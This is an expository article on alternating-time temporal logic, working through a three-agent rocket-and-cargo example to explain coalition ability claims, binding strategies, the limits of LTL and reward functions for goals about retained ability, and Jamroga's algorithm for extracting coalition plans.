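# Agent goals in alternating-time temporal logic: what a coalition can enforce, and how this differs from planning with temporal goals

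## Background: courses of events, temporal formulas and coalitions

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements whose truth depends on how events unfold. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed using one of these languages to specify what a continuously running program must do, and engineers now use several of them to find faults in industrial designs. A temporal formula can express that every request eventually gets an answer, or that two trains are never on the same stretch of track.

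Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends temporal logic with agents who make choices. An ATL formula expresses that a group of agents, called a coalition, can make a temporal statement true by coordinating their actions, whatever the other agents do. A coalition may have a single member, contain every agent, or be empty. The agents who are not in the coalition are called outsiders. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the standard definition of ATL.

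### A rocket, some cargo and three agents

A rocket that flies between London and Paris will illustrate the definitions. Jamroga's *Strategic Planning through Model Checking of ATL Formulae* adapted the example from a planning problem of Blum and Furst, and *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios* (Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2005) used it again. The rocket is in London or Paris, its tank is full or empty, and a piece of cargo is in London, in Paris or inside the rocket, so there are twelve possible situations, or states. The short names in the table are atomic propositions, the simplest statements that can be true or false at a state.

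| State | Rocket | Tank | Cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London (roL) | empty (nofuel) | London (caL) |
| 2 | London (roL) | full (fuelOK) | London (caL) |
| 3 | Paris (roP) | empty (nofuel) | London (caL) |
| 4 | Paris (roP) | full (fuelOK) | London (caL) |
| 5 | London (roL) | empty (nofuel) | in the rocket (caR) |
| 6 | London (roL) | full (fuelOK) | in the rocket (caR) |
| 7 | Paris (roP) | empty (nofuel) | in the rocket (caR) |
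| 8 | Paris (roP) | full (fuelOK) | in the rocket (caR) |
| 9 | London (roL) | empty (nofuel) | Paris (caP) |
| 10 | London (roL) | full (fuelOK) | Paris (caP) |
| 11 | Paris (roP) | empty (nofuel) | Paris (caP) |
| 12 | Paris (roP) | full (fuelOK) | Paris (caP) |

Agent 1 can load the cargo, unload it or move the rocket. Agent 2 can unload the cargo or move the rocket. Agent 3 can load the cargo or fuel the rocket. Each of them can also stay idle.

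All three agents act at the same time, so the example needs rules for conflicts. Moving has the highest priority. If one agent moves the rocket while another tries to load the cargo, only the move takes place. When nobody moves the rocket, the cargo goes aboard if more agents load than unload, comes off if more unload than load, and stays where it is if the numbers are equal. Fuelling works only when the tank is empty, and it can happen alongside loading or unloading. The rocket cannot move without fuel, and every flight empties the tank.

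Much of what follows depends on the vote. Agent 1 can vote to load or unload the cargo. Agent 2 has no load action, so it can only vote to unload, and agent 3 has no unload action, so it can only vote to load.

### Paths, and formulas about paths

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow from the one before it through some combination of the agents' actions. It is one complete course of events. Take the path

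1, 5, 6, 7, 11, 11, 11, …

On this path the cargo is loaded, the tank is filled, the rocket flies to Paris, the cargo is unloaded, and then nothing changes. Paths are infinite because the field developed around programs that run indefinitely, such as controllers and operating systems. Many games and tasks end, however, and *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) covers finite paths as well as infinite ones, with otherwise the same syntax as in 2002.

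Four operators build statements about paths. Each of the following examples is true of the path above.

- X φ ("next"): φ is true one step later. Example: X caR, because the second state is 5 and the cargo is then in the rocket.
- F φ ("finally"): φ is true now or at some later point. Example: F caP, because the path reaches state 11.
- G φ ("globally"): φ is true now and at every later point. Example: G (fuelOK → caR), because whenever the tank is full the cargo is aboard.
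- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every point before that. Example: roL U roP, because the rocket is in London until it is in Paris.

The last operator is stricter than "until" in ordinary English. On the path 1, 1, 1, … the rocket stays in London for ever, but roL U roP is false because the rocket never gets to Paris.

To state this exactly, write λ for a path, λ[i] for its state at position i (counting from 0), and λ[i,∞] for the rest of the path from position i on. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Then:

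```
λ ⊨ p         iff  the atomic proposition p is true at λ[0]
λ ⊨ X φ       iff  λ[1,∞] ⊨ φ
λ ⊨ φ U ψ     iff  for some i ≥ 0, λ[i,∞] ⊨ ψ,
                   and λ[j,∞] ⊨ φ for every j with 0 ≤ j < i
```

The other two operators are abbreviations: F φ stands for true U φ, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ. (Alur and colleagues write a circle, a diamond and a square for X, F and G. The letters are now more common.)

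The order in which operators are combined matters. F G caP means that from some point on the cargo stays in Paris. G F caP means that the cargo is in Paris infinitely often. If the agents carry the cargo back and forth between the cities forever, the resulting path satisfies G F caP but not F G caP.

A formula such as F caP is a path formula, which is true or false of a whole path. A formula such as caP is a state formula, which is true or false at a single state. We cannot say whether F caP is true at state 1 without specifying which paths to consider, because the cargo reaches Paris on some paths from state 1 but not on others.

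### One future or many

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed, has only path formulas. By convention, a system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its paths do. This quantification over all paths is fixed, so no LTL formula expresses that a system has at least one path on which the cargo arrives.

Computation tree logic (CTL) includes the quantifier over paths in the formula. A F φ is true at a state if φ comes about on all paths that start there, and E F φ is true if φ comes about on at least one. At state 1 of the rocket example, E F caP is true, but A F caP is false because the three agents might all stay idle forever. CTL treats time as a tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* distinguishes linear models, in which time is a line, from tree-like models, which combine a fixed past with a future that may branch. In CTL, every temporal operator must have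 its own A or E directly in front of it. CTL*, a richer language, drops that restriction, so E G F caP is a formula of CTL* but not of CTL.

"All" and "some" are enough for what Alur and colleagues call a closed system, one whose behaviour depends only on its own state. Most components of real systems are open, meaning that they interact with an environment that also makes choices. For an open system, there is a third question: can the system choose so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses? Researchers had already studied forms of this question. In program synthesis, they looked for a program that meets a requirement for every possible input, and in supervisory control, for a controller that keeps a machine within safe states even though it cannot control some of the machine's transitions. Researchers in these fields kept the old formulas and reinterpreted them, whereas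 Alur and colleagues extended the language so that formulas could express the question directly.

Their example of the difference is a protocol for shared computer memory, which engineers had already checked with CTL. The protocol must ensure that no processor a ever permanently loses access to a memory cell. The CTL version required that, at every reachable state, there is some path on which a eventually reads and some path on which a eventually writes. That condition holds even if a gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL version replaces "there is some path" with "a has a strategy", and so guarantees access no matter what the other processors do.

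The stronger form also has a practical advantage. If a designer shows that a component on its own has a strategy for reaching some state against every environment, the result still holds when the component becomes part of a larger system, whereas a result showing only that some path leads there may fail.

### Concurrent game structures and strategies

To record which agent chose which action, ATL uses a model called a concurrent game structure. It has a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, and a labelling that specifies which atomic propositions are true at each state. Each agent has a nonempty set of available actions at each state. A transition function assigns exactly one next state to each combination of a state and one action per agent.

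The rocket example is such a structure. At state 1 the tank is empty, so nobody can move the rocket. Agent 1 can load, unload or idle, agent 2 can unload or idle, and agent 3 can load, fuel or idle. This gives eighteen combinations of actions. Eight of them leave the system in state 1, five lead to state 2 and four lead to state 5. Only one, in which agent 1 loads, agent 2 idles and agent 3 fuels, leads to state 6, where the cargo is aboard and the tank is full.

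The agents' actions together determine the next state. Games in which the players take turns are the special case where, at each state, only one agent has more than one action. CTL models are a simpler case with a single agent. The definition does not include chance, but Jamroga notes that one can represent an uncertain outcome by adding another agent, "nature", whose choice determines it.

A strategy for an agent is a rule that fixes the agent's action in every situation. Alur and colleagues let the action depend on the whole history, the finite sequence of states so far. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. A joint strategy for a coalition A consists of one strategy for each member. The outcomes of a joint strategy s from a state q, written out(q, s), are the paths from q on which every member of A acts as s prescribes at every step, while the agents outside A do anything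 the structure allows.

### The language of ability

The characteristic formula of ATL is the ability claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, where A is a coalition and φ is a path formula. Its truth condition is:

```
q ⊨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ   iff   there is a joint strategy s for A such that
                   λ ⊨ φ for every path λ in out(q, s)
```

In other words, the members of A can act in a way that makes φ true on every course of events that can result. The definition has an "exists" followed by a "for all", so the coalition must commit to one strategy that works against everything the outsiders might do. Alur and colleagues describe this as a game. In each round, a protagonist picks actions for the members of A, and then an antagonist picks actions for the outsiders. The protagonist wins if the resulting path satisfies φ. Real outsiders may not be hostile, or even aware that A is trying to do anything, but a strategy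 that defeats the antagonist also works against them.

Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, use "goal" for the path formula inside the claim, and set aside whether the agents want it or how they came to want it. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F caP is therefore about what agent 1 can bring about, whether or not agent 1 wants it.

There are two versions of the language. In the larger one, ATL*, state formulas χ and path formulas φ follow this grammar, with p for any atomic proposition:

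```
χ ::= p | ¬χ | χ ∧ χ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ
φ ::= χ | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ
```

The first line makes every ability claim a state formula. The second line makes every state formula a path formula as well. A state formula is true of a path if it is true at the path's first state. Ability claims can therefore occur inside other ability claims.

The smaller language, plain ATL, allows a temporal operator only directly behind a coalition:

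```
χ ::= p | ¬χ | χ ∧ χ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X χ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G χ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(χ U χ)
```

Here G needs its own clause because it can no longer be written as ¬F¬, which would put a negation sign between the coalition and the operator. F does not need one, since ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F χ abbreviates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U χ).

The restriction rules out some natural goals. For example, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G F p, which means that A can make p true infinitely often, is a formula of ATL* but not of ATL. The nearest ATL formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, means only that A can forever keep open a way to make p true. Jamroga describes a system with one agent who can forever keep open a way to win but who, after winning once, can never win again. In that system, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win is true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G F win is false.

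Because of this restriction, checking ATL formulas takes far less computation. Bulling and colleagues also note that memoryless and history-based strategies make the same ATL formulas true. This fails for ATL*, as the rocket example shows. Suppose all three agents, starting in state 1, want to wait for exactly one step and then load, which is the path formula X (caL ∧ nofuel) ∧ X X caR. The first half forces the system to remain in state 1 for a step. Agents with history-based strategies can idle first and load afterwards. But a memoryless strategy makes them repeat the same action whenever they are in state 1, so if they wait once, they wait there for ever.

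CTL's two path quantifiers are special cases of ATL's coalition operator. If the coalition A is empty, there is only one "joint strategy", and its outcomes from q are all the paths from q. So ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ means that φ is true on all paths, which is CTL's quantifier A. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X roL is true at state 1 because the tank is empty, so the rocket will still be in London one step later whatever anyone does. If the coalition contains every agent, each joint strategy leaves exactly one path from q. Every path from q is the outcome of some history-based joint strategy, so for the rocket ⟨⟨1,2,3⟩⟩φ means that φ is true on at least one path, which is CTL's quantifier E. ATL goes beyond CTL only with coalitions that contain some but not all of the agents.

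### Who can deliver the cargo?

In state 1, the rocket and the cargo are in London and the tank is empty. Agent 1 cannot guarantee alone that the cargo gets to Paris, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F caP is false at state 1. Agent 1 can load, fly and unload, but only agent 3 can fuel the rocket, and if agent 3 stays idle forever, the rocket never leaves London. Every strategy of agent 1 therefore has at least one outcome in which the cargo never arrives, and one such outcome is enough to make the formula false, however unlikely it is.

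From state 1, agents 1 and 3 can together ensure that caP eventually holds, so ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is true there. The following strategy works, but confirming this requires checking at each step how agent 2 could interfere.

1. In state 1 both load. Agent 2 may vote to unload, but loses by two votes to one. The next state is 5.
2. In state 5 agent 3 fuels the rocket and agent 1 loads again. The cargo is already aboard, so the second "load" looks pointless, but it cancels agent 2's vote to unload. The next state is 6.
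3. In state 6 agent 1 moves the rocket. Moving has priority over anything agent 2 does with the cargo. The next state is 7.
4. In state 7 agent 1 unloads and agent 3 stays idle. Agent 2 has no load action and cannot object. The next state is 11, and caP is true.

The strategy allows only one route, 1, 5, 6, 7, 11, although agent 2 has a choice at every step. If agents 1 and 3 stay idle from then on, the cargo remains in Paris, so the stronger ATL* claim ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F G caP is also true.

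A coalition can ensure delivery from state 1 only if it includes both agent 1 and agent 3. There may be no fuel without agent 3. If agent 1 is left out, agents 2 and 3 have at most one vote for loading, which agent 1 can always cancel by voting to unload.

If a coalition cannot enforce a formula, it does not follow that the remaining agents can prevent it. Jamroga remarks in passing that they always have a strategy to do so, which is true for games in which players take turns but can fail when players choose simultaneously. Alur and colleagues show this with a two-player game in which each player has two moves and p becomes true exactly when the moves match. Player 1 cannot guarantee p in the next state, and player 2 cannot prevent it.

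The same thing happens in the rocket example. Consider the property, at state 1, that in the next state the cargo is aboard if and only if the tank is full. Agent 3 cannot guarantee it. If agent 3 fuels, the others can idle, leaving the tank full and the cargo on the ground. If agent 3 loads or idles, agent 1 can load while agent 2 idles, leaving the cargo aboard and the tank empty. Agents 1 and 2 cannot prevent the property either. If agent 1 loads and agent 2 idles, the property holds when agent 3 happens to fuel. For every other combination of their actions, it holds when agent 3 happens to idle.

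A coalition may also be able to enforce each of two goals separately but not both together. At state 1, agents 2 and 3 can keep the rocket in London forever by never fuelling it, so ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩G roL is true. They can also send it to Paris by fuelling it and then moving it, so ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F roP is true. But ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩(G roL ∧ F roP) is false, since no path satisfies both goals. The conflict is not always this obvious. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) extends ATL* with claims that a single strategy secures both a temporal goal and a minimum long-run average payoff. Checking the two parts separately does not, in general, settle the combined claim there either.

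Agents 2 and 3 can keep the rocket in London while remaining able to send it to Paris. Jamroga and colleagues express this with the nested formula ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩G (roL ∧ ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F roP), which is true at state 1. ATL evaluates the inner formula afresh at each state along the path, so agents 2 and 3 may drop the strategy that has kept the rocket in London. Some logicians find this odd, since game theorists usually think of a strategy as a complete plan for all future moves. Bulling and colleagues describe variants of ATL in which strategies are irrevocable. In those variants the formula is false, because agents committed to always keeping the rocket in London cannot also be able to send it to Paris.

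## The difference between having a goal and being able to enforce it

Suppose agent 1 in the rocket example wants the cargo to get to Paris. Its goal is the path formula F caP. The state formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F caP is true exactly when agent 1 can guarantee that the cargo gets there. Being able to enforce a goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for the goal to be achieved.

The path 1, 5, 6, 7, 11, 11, … satisfies agent 1's goal, but ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F caP is false until the path reaches state 11, because even in Paris agent 3 can cancel agent 1's vote to unload. On the path 1, 1, 1, …, F caP is false because nobody acts. Yet ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is true all along this path, since agents 1 and 3 can deliver the cargo from any of the twelve states by following a joint plan that Jamroga gives.

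A goal can also be about an ability. The rocket's owner may not mind where the cargo is, as long as agents 1 and 3 always remain able to deliver it. That goal is G ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP. It contains an ability claim, but it is still a path formula, so we can ask which coalitions can enforce it.

| Formula | What it is | On the path 1, 1, 1, … |
|---|---|---|
| F caP | a goal | false |
| ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP | an ability claim | true at every state |
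| G ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP | a goal about an ability | true |

To express that an agent has one of these goals takes a further operator.

### Two abilities do not make one

If a path satisfies F p and also satisfies F q, it satisfies F p ∧ F q. Ability claims do not combine in this way. Let an agent a start in state s and choose once between two branches:

```
s --left-->  L    p is true, and the system stays here for ever
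s --right--> R    q is true, and the system stays here for ever
```

Going left makes F p true, and going right makes F q true, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F q is true at s. But no path visits both L and R, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q) is false. The second formula always implies the first, because a strategy that secures both goals secures each of them. The first doesn't imply the second, because each ability claim requires only that some strategy exists. The two claims can rest on different strategies, and the agent can follow only one.

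In the earlier example, keeping the rocket in London contradicted sending it to Paris. The two goals here are consistent, because agent a could achieve both by going left first if there were a road from L to R. So even when goals are consistent, one has to look at the model to find out whether an agent can achieve them together.

Jamroga asks what plan a program should return for a conjunction of ability claims. In his example, the agent can stay at the start forever, and it can also eventually halt the system. It has a plan for each, but no single plan achieves both.

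### Nested claims and the freedom to change strategy

The same problem is harder to see when one ability claim is nested inside another. In Jamroga's system where an agent can win only once, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win is true at the initial state, even though the agent cannot win infinitely often. Evaluating the formula from the outside in shows why.

The outer operator requires a strategy that keeps ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win true at every point of the resulting path. The strategy "stay in the initial state for ever" does this. At each point, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win is true if a has some strategy for winning from there, even if a does not win by staying. Agent a could always leave and win, so staying makes the whole formula true even though a never wins.

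Nesting does not always have this effect. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F q) means that a can get to a state where p is true and from which it can get to q. Agent a can follow one strategy until it reaches that state and then switch to a second strategy that gets to q. Together, these form a single history-based strategy that guarantees F (p ∧ F q). When the outer operator is G, a can never switch, because the outer strategy has to keep its condition true forever.

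### Strategies that stay binding

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, study what happens if agents may not switch. Their example is an agent a that would like to be able to use a shared resource whenever it needs to. Let p mean that a controls the resource:

```
q1 --wait--> q1
q1 --take--> q2 ----> q3 ----> q3 ----> ...
p is true only at q2
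```

In ordinary ATL, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true at q1 because agent a can wait forever, and at every moment it could take the resource instead. But the agent keeps this option only if it never takes the resource, since after one use the system moves to q3 and stays there.

In the alternative semantics, a coalition that has chosen a strategy must keep to it. Formally, one removes from the model every action of the coalition's members that the strategy does not prescribe, and evaluates the rest of the formula in the reduced model. If agent a chooses to wait forever, only the loop at q1 remains, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is false there. If agent a chooses to take the resource at some point, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is false from q2 onwards. Either way, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is false.

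Memory now makes a difference, which it does not in plain ATL. These are the truth values of four formulas at q1:

| Formula | Ordinary ATL | Binding, memoryless | Binding, history-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p | true | true | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X p | false | false | true |

To make ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p true, a has to wait once in q1 and then take the resource there, which no memoryless strategy allows. The formula in the last row changes from false to true. In ordinary ATL, it requires a to reach a state after which p comes next whatever the agents do, including a, and no such state is within reach. But if a is committed to waiting once and then taking the resource, p is inevitable. Formulas without nested ability claims keep their truth values.

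Ågotnes and colleagues prove a general rule behind these changes. Once a coalition has committed to a strategy, its members have no choices left, so they can be deleted from every coalition further inside the formula. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F win becomes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F win. With history-based strategies, the new formula is true exactly when a can win infinitely often. The binding semantics thus gives the nested formula the meaning of ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G F win, which plain ATL cannot express. But the nested formula no longer means that a keeps an option open, because a has already committed to a complete strategy. Its inner part describes only what will happen.

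Binding also affects claims about what other agents can do. In the rocket example, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X caR means that agents 1 and 2 can act so that agent 3 is always able to have the cargo aboard one step later. In ordinary ATL this is false at state 1, because ⟨⟨3⟩⟩X caR requires agent 3 to succeed even if agents 1 and 2 vote to unload. If strategies bind, it is true, because agents 1 and 2 can commit to staying idle, and agent 3 can rely on that commitment to load the cargo whenever it chooses.

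Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, object to a different feature of nested claims. Logicians often restrict a coalition to strategies that use limited memory or limited information, but the usual definitions don't restrict outsiders in the same way. The same agent can therefore have poor memory where a formula lists it as a member and perfect memory where the formula treats it as an outsider. In their example of autonomous cars with limited sensors, a check may find that some of the cars cannot achieve a goal only because the definition gives the other cars abilities they lack. Zhang and colleagues instead fix each agent's type of strategy in the model.

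Binding strategies have drawbacks too, since some laws of ATL fail under them. In ATL, if φ is true at some possible next state, all the agents together can make φ true next. Now let φ be the claim that all the agents together can make p true one step later and can also make p false one step later. Some next state may offer both possibilities, but if the agents have already committed to a complete strategy when they arrive there, only one remains. The law still holds when φ is an atomic proposition, so replacing an atomic proposition with an arbitrary formula can turn a valid law into an invalid one.

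The binding semantics is also sensitive to details of the model that make no difference to the truth of ATL formulas. Suppose two models differ only in that one has two copies of a certain state, with the same atomic propositions and possible continuations. Every ATL formula has the same truth value in both models. But if strategies bind, agent 1 can commit to a different action in each copy, and agent 2 can then choose between the outcomes by choosing which copy to enter. Without the duplicate, agent 2 has no such choice. Ågotnes and colleagues construct a formula that is true in one such model and false in the other, and conclude that ATL cannot express ability under binding strategies.

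They do not claim that the ordinary reading is wrong, because binding strategies suit the design of an automatic controller, which follows its program once installed. They also mention intermediate versions, in which an agent must keep to its strategy only until it achieves the goal. However, only a semantics that lets an agent reconsider can express that an option remains open to that agent.

### Why LTL cannot express a retained ability

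Restating "always remain able to reach p" as a condition on events alone would avoid nested formulas, and LTL is the natural language to try. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, an LTL formula is an ATL* path formula in which the only state formulas are atomic propositions, so its truth depends only on which atomic propositions are true at each position of the path.

Two small models show that no LTL formula can express the ability to enforce a goal. Each has a single agent, a, and p is true only at state v.

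```
Model M                      Model N
u --stay-->  u               u --stay-->  u
u --go---->  v               u --go---->  v
v ---------> v               v ---------> v
                             u --break--> d
                             d ---------> d
```

From u, both models allow the same sequences of atomic propositions. In each sequence, p is either false forever, or false for one or more steps and then true forever. State d adds no new sequence, because a path that ends in d produces the same sequence as a path that stays in u. An LTL formula is therefore true of all paths from u in model M if and only if it is true of all paths from u in model N.

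The goal G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p distinguishes the models. In M, the agent can get to v from every state, so the goal is true of every path. In N, it is false of the path u, d, d, …, because no path leads from d to v. An LTL formula equivalent to this goal would have to be true of u, u, u, … in M and false of u, d, d, … in N. No LTL formula can separate those two paths, because the same atomic propositions are true at every position of both.

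With only one agent, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ means the same as CTL's "on some path", so the difference between having a goal and being able to enforce it already appears between LTL and CTL. AI planning also uses this distinction. A plan is strong cyclic if success always remains reachable while the agent follows it.

We could add an atomic proposition "able" that is true at exactly those states where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true, and then write the goal as G able. This works, but we would have to compute where "able" is true for each new model. In the rocket example, the existing proposition fuelOK already serves this purpose. Agent 1 can move the rocket exactly when the tank is full, so "always remain able to move the rocket" is true of the same paths as G fuelOK. If engineers added a launch lock controlled by agent 3, the two goals would no longer be true of the same paths, and only the goal about ability would still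 express what the owner wants.

### Reward functions and retained ability

In reinforcement learning, designers specify a task with a reward function R instead of a formula. R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask whether a reward function can express the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its start state. They call such tasks "modal" because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. LTL is not modal in their sense, because it describes only what actually happens.

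They define a modal reward function as one with a third input, the environment's transition function, which determines where each action leads. It can thus deduct a point whenever the agent enters a state from which there is no way back. An ordinary reward function expresses a modal one if both rank all policies in the same order. Their theorem has two parts:

- In any one environment, some ordinary reward function ranks the policies as the modal one does.
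- No single ordinary reward function does so in all environments, unless the modal reward's dependence on the environment makes no difference to the rankings.

The first part uses the same trick as "able", which is to work out which states allow a return and write the answer into the rewards. A variant of model N illustrates the second part. The agent starts in u, from which it can reach v, and it can also move to d. In one environment an action at d leads to v, while in the other the same action has no effect. The task deducts a point for each step the agent spends in a state from which it cannot reach v.

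In the environment with a way out of d, the agent never loses a point, so all policies must rank equally. If there is no way out, staying in u forever must rank above moving to d and staying there. An ordinary reward function cannot meet both requirements, because each of these two policies produces the same states and actions in both environments and so receives the same total reward in both.

Skalse and Abate call the proof straightforward. The theorem's significance depends on two decisions they make before it. One is to require the correct ranking of all policies. If only the desired policy had to rank first, an ordinary reward function would exist for any policy that picks one definite action in each state. They reject this weaker standard because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

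The other decision is to ask for one reward function that works in every environment. A designer who knows the environment can list the states that allow a return. Skalse and Abate answer that this is laborious, and that the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments one does not yet know. That is a good reason for a designer to want modal rewards, but it is weaker support for the conclusion of their earlier workshop paper. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* uses modal tasks and two other classes to argue against the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Modal tasks refute this hypothesis only if the same signal has to work in every environment. Tasks with several competing rewards make a stronger case, because most of them have no equivalent single reward even in one fixed environment.

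The choice of standard also matters when relating these results to a broader survey, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, including Skalse, 2023), which compares seventeen ways of specifying objectives, including LTL. There, one formalism counts as at least as expressive as another if, in each environment taken separately, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. By that test, modal rewards add nothing to ordinary ones, as the first part of the theorem implies. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, whose objection concerns carrying one specification from environment to environment.

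Skalse and Abate compare telling an agent never to enter an unsafe state with telling it never to enter a state from which an unsafe one is quickly reachable. A designer may want to give the second instruction when training an agent in a simulation and then using it in the real world, because it leaves a margin for error if the simulation underestimates some risk.

Skalse and Abate also sketch how an agent might learn such tasks. Alongside its main task, the agent estimates how well it could do at a side task, such as returning to the start, from its current state. The estimate must assume the best policy for the side task, not the policy the agent is following, just as the inner operator in ATL allows a fresh choice of strategy. The reward for the main task can then depend on this estimate. For instance, the agent might get no reward for entering a state from which it could not return. They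 leave building and testing the method to future work.

Their framework has one agent, and they note that it arguably leaves out the instruction never to enter a state where the agent could not receive feedback. That instruction involves a second agent, h, who gives the feedback. ATL* can express it as G ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F feedback. In the usual reading of ATL, h must be able to get the feedback through, whatever the learning agent does.

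## Computing a coalition's plan from its formula

The standard procedure for checking whether a coalition can enforce a goal comes from Alur and colleagues. It starts from the states where the goal is already true and works backwards, collecting the states from which the coalition can guarantee reaching the goal. The original procedure returns only these states, but in 2004 Jamroga changed it to also return the coalition's actions, which together make up a plan.

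### One step back

Jamroga's algorithm repeats a single operation, pre. Given a coalition A and a set of states Q, pre finds every state from which A can force the next state to be in Q, and pairs it with each joint action that does so:

```
pre(A, Q) = { (q, σ) : σ is a joint action of A at q, and every
                       response by the outsiders leads from q into Q }
```

For the coalition of agents 1 and 3, let Q contain states 9 to 12, where the cargo is in Paris. In state 7, the rocket is in Paris with the cargo aboard and an empty tank. If agent 1 unloads and agent 3 idles, the cargo comes off the rocket whatever agent 2 does, so pre includes state 7 with this joint action. State 8 differs only in that the tank is full. Pre does not include state 8 because moving has priority over unloading, so agent 2 can fly the rocket back to London with the cargo still aboard.

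A plan is a set of such pairs. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ, one application of pre gives the plan. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, the algorithm works in rounds:

1. Put every state where φ is already true into the plan, with a dash instead of an action.
2. Apply pre to the set of states now in the plan.
3. Add the resulting pairs for states that are not yet in the plan, and discard the others.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a round adds no state.

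The discarding in step 3 prevents the coalition from repeating the same states for ever. Once state 7 is in the plan, idling there also passes the test in step 2, because the plan already contains both possible next states. If agents 1 and 3 idle, the next state is 11 if agent 2 unloads and 7 otherwise. A coalition that followed the entry for idling could therefore stay in state 7 for ever.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ), the algorithm starts from the states where ψ is true and adds only states where φ is true. For example, ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩(caR U caP) requires the cargo to stay aboard until it is in Paris. The algorithm therefore adds states 5 to 8 but never states 1 to 4, where the cargo is in London.

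### The plans for delivering the cargo

Jamroga prints the finished plans for F caP without the rounds. Working through the rounds by hand for agents 1 and 3 gives this order:

| Round | State added | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 9, 10, 11, 12 | – | – | goal already achieved |
| 1 | 7 | unload | idle | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | move | idle | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | load | fuel | 6 |
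| 4 | 1 | load | load | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | unload | idle | 12, or 5 if agent 2 moves the rocket |
| 5 | 4 | move | idle | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | idle | fuel | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | load | load | 6, or 3 if agent 2 moves the rocket |

The result matches Jamroga's published plan in all twelve states.

The round number is also the largest number of steps the coalition may need. State 2 comes last because its tank, unlike the one in state 1, is already full, so agent 2 can fly the rocket to Paris without the cargo. If that happens, agents 1 and 3 must refuel the rocket, bring it back and start again. This takes seven steps in all, compared with three if agent 2 does nothing.

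In state 2, pre also accepts any joint action in which agent 1 moves the rocket, since this leads to state 3. The coalition would then send the empty rocket to Paris itself. This route is longer than necessary, but it works, because every recorded action leads only to states from earlier rounds. The formula F caP sets no deadline, so the algorithm does not favor the shorter route.

For agent 1 alone, the first round adds no states. In states 7 and 8, agent 3 can cancel agent 1's vote to unload, and from every other state outside the goal, the cargo cannot reach Paris in one step. Agent 1 therefore wins only in states 9 to 12.

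Agents 1 and 2 do better. The first round adds states 7 and 8, because their two votes to unload beat agent 3's vote to load and nobody else can move the rocket. The second round adds state 6, where they fly to Paris, and the third adds state 2, where agent 1 loads while agent 2 stays idle. The algorithm then stops. It leaves out states 1, 3 and 5 because the tank is empty and agent 3 may refuse to fill it. It also leaves out state 4, where the tank is full but the rocket is in Paris and the cargo in London, so fetching the cargo uses up the fuel.

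### Keeping a condition true, and blocking a goal

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, the algorithm shrinks a set instead of growing one. It starts with all the states where φ is true and removes those from which A cannot force the next state to be in the set. Each removal can make other states fail this test, so the algorithm repeats it until the set stops shrinking. The plan consists of the actions that keep the system inside the final set, and it may revisit the same states indefinitely.

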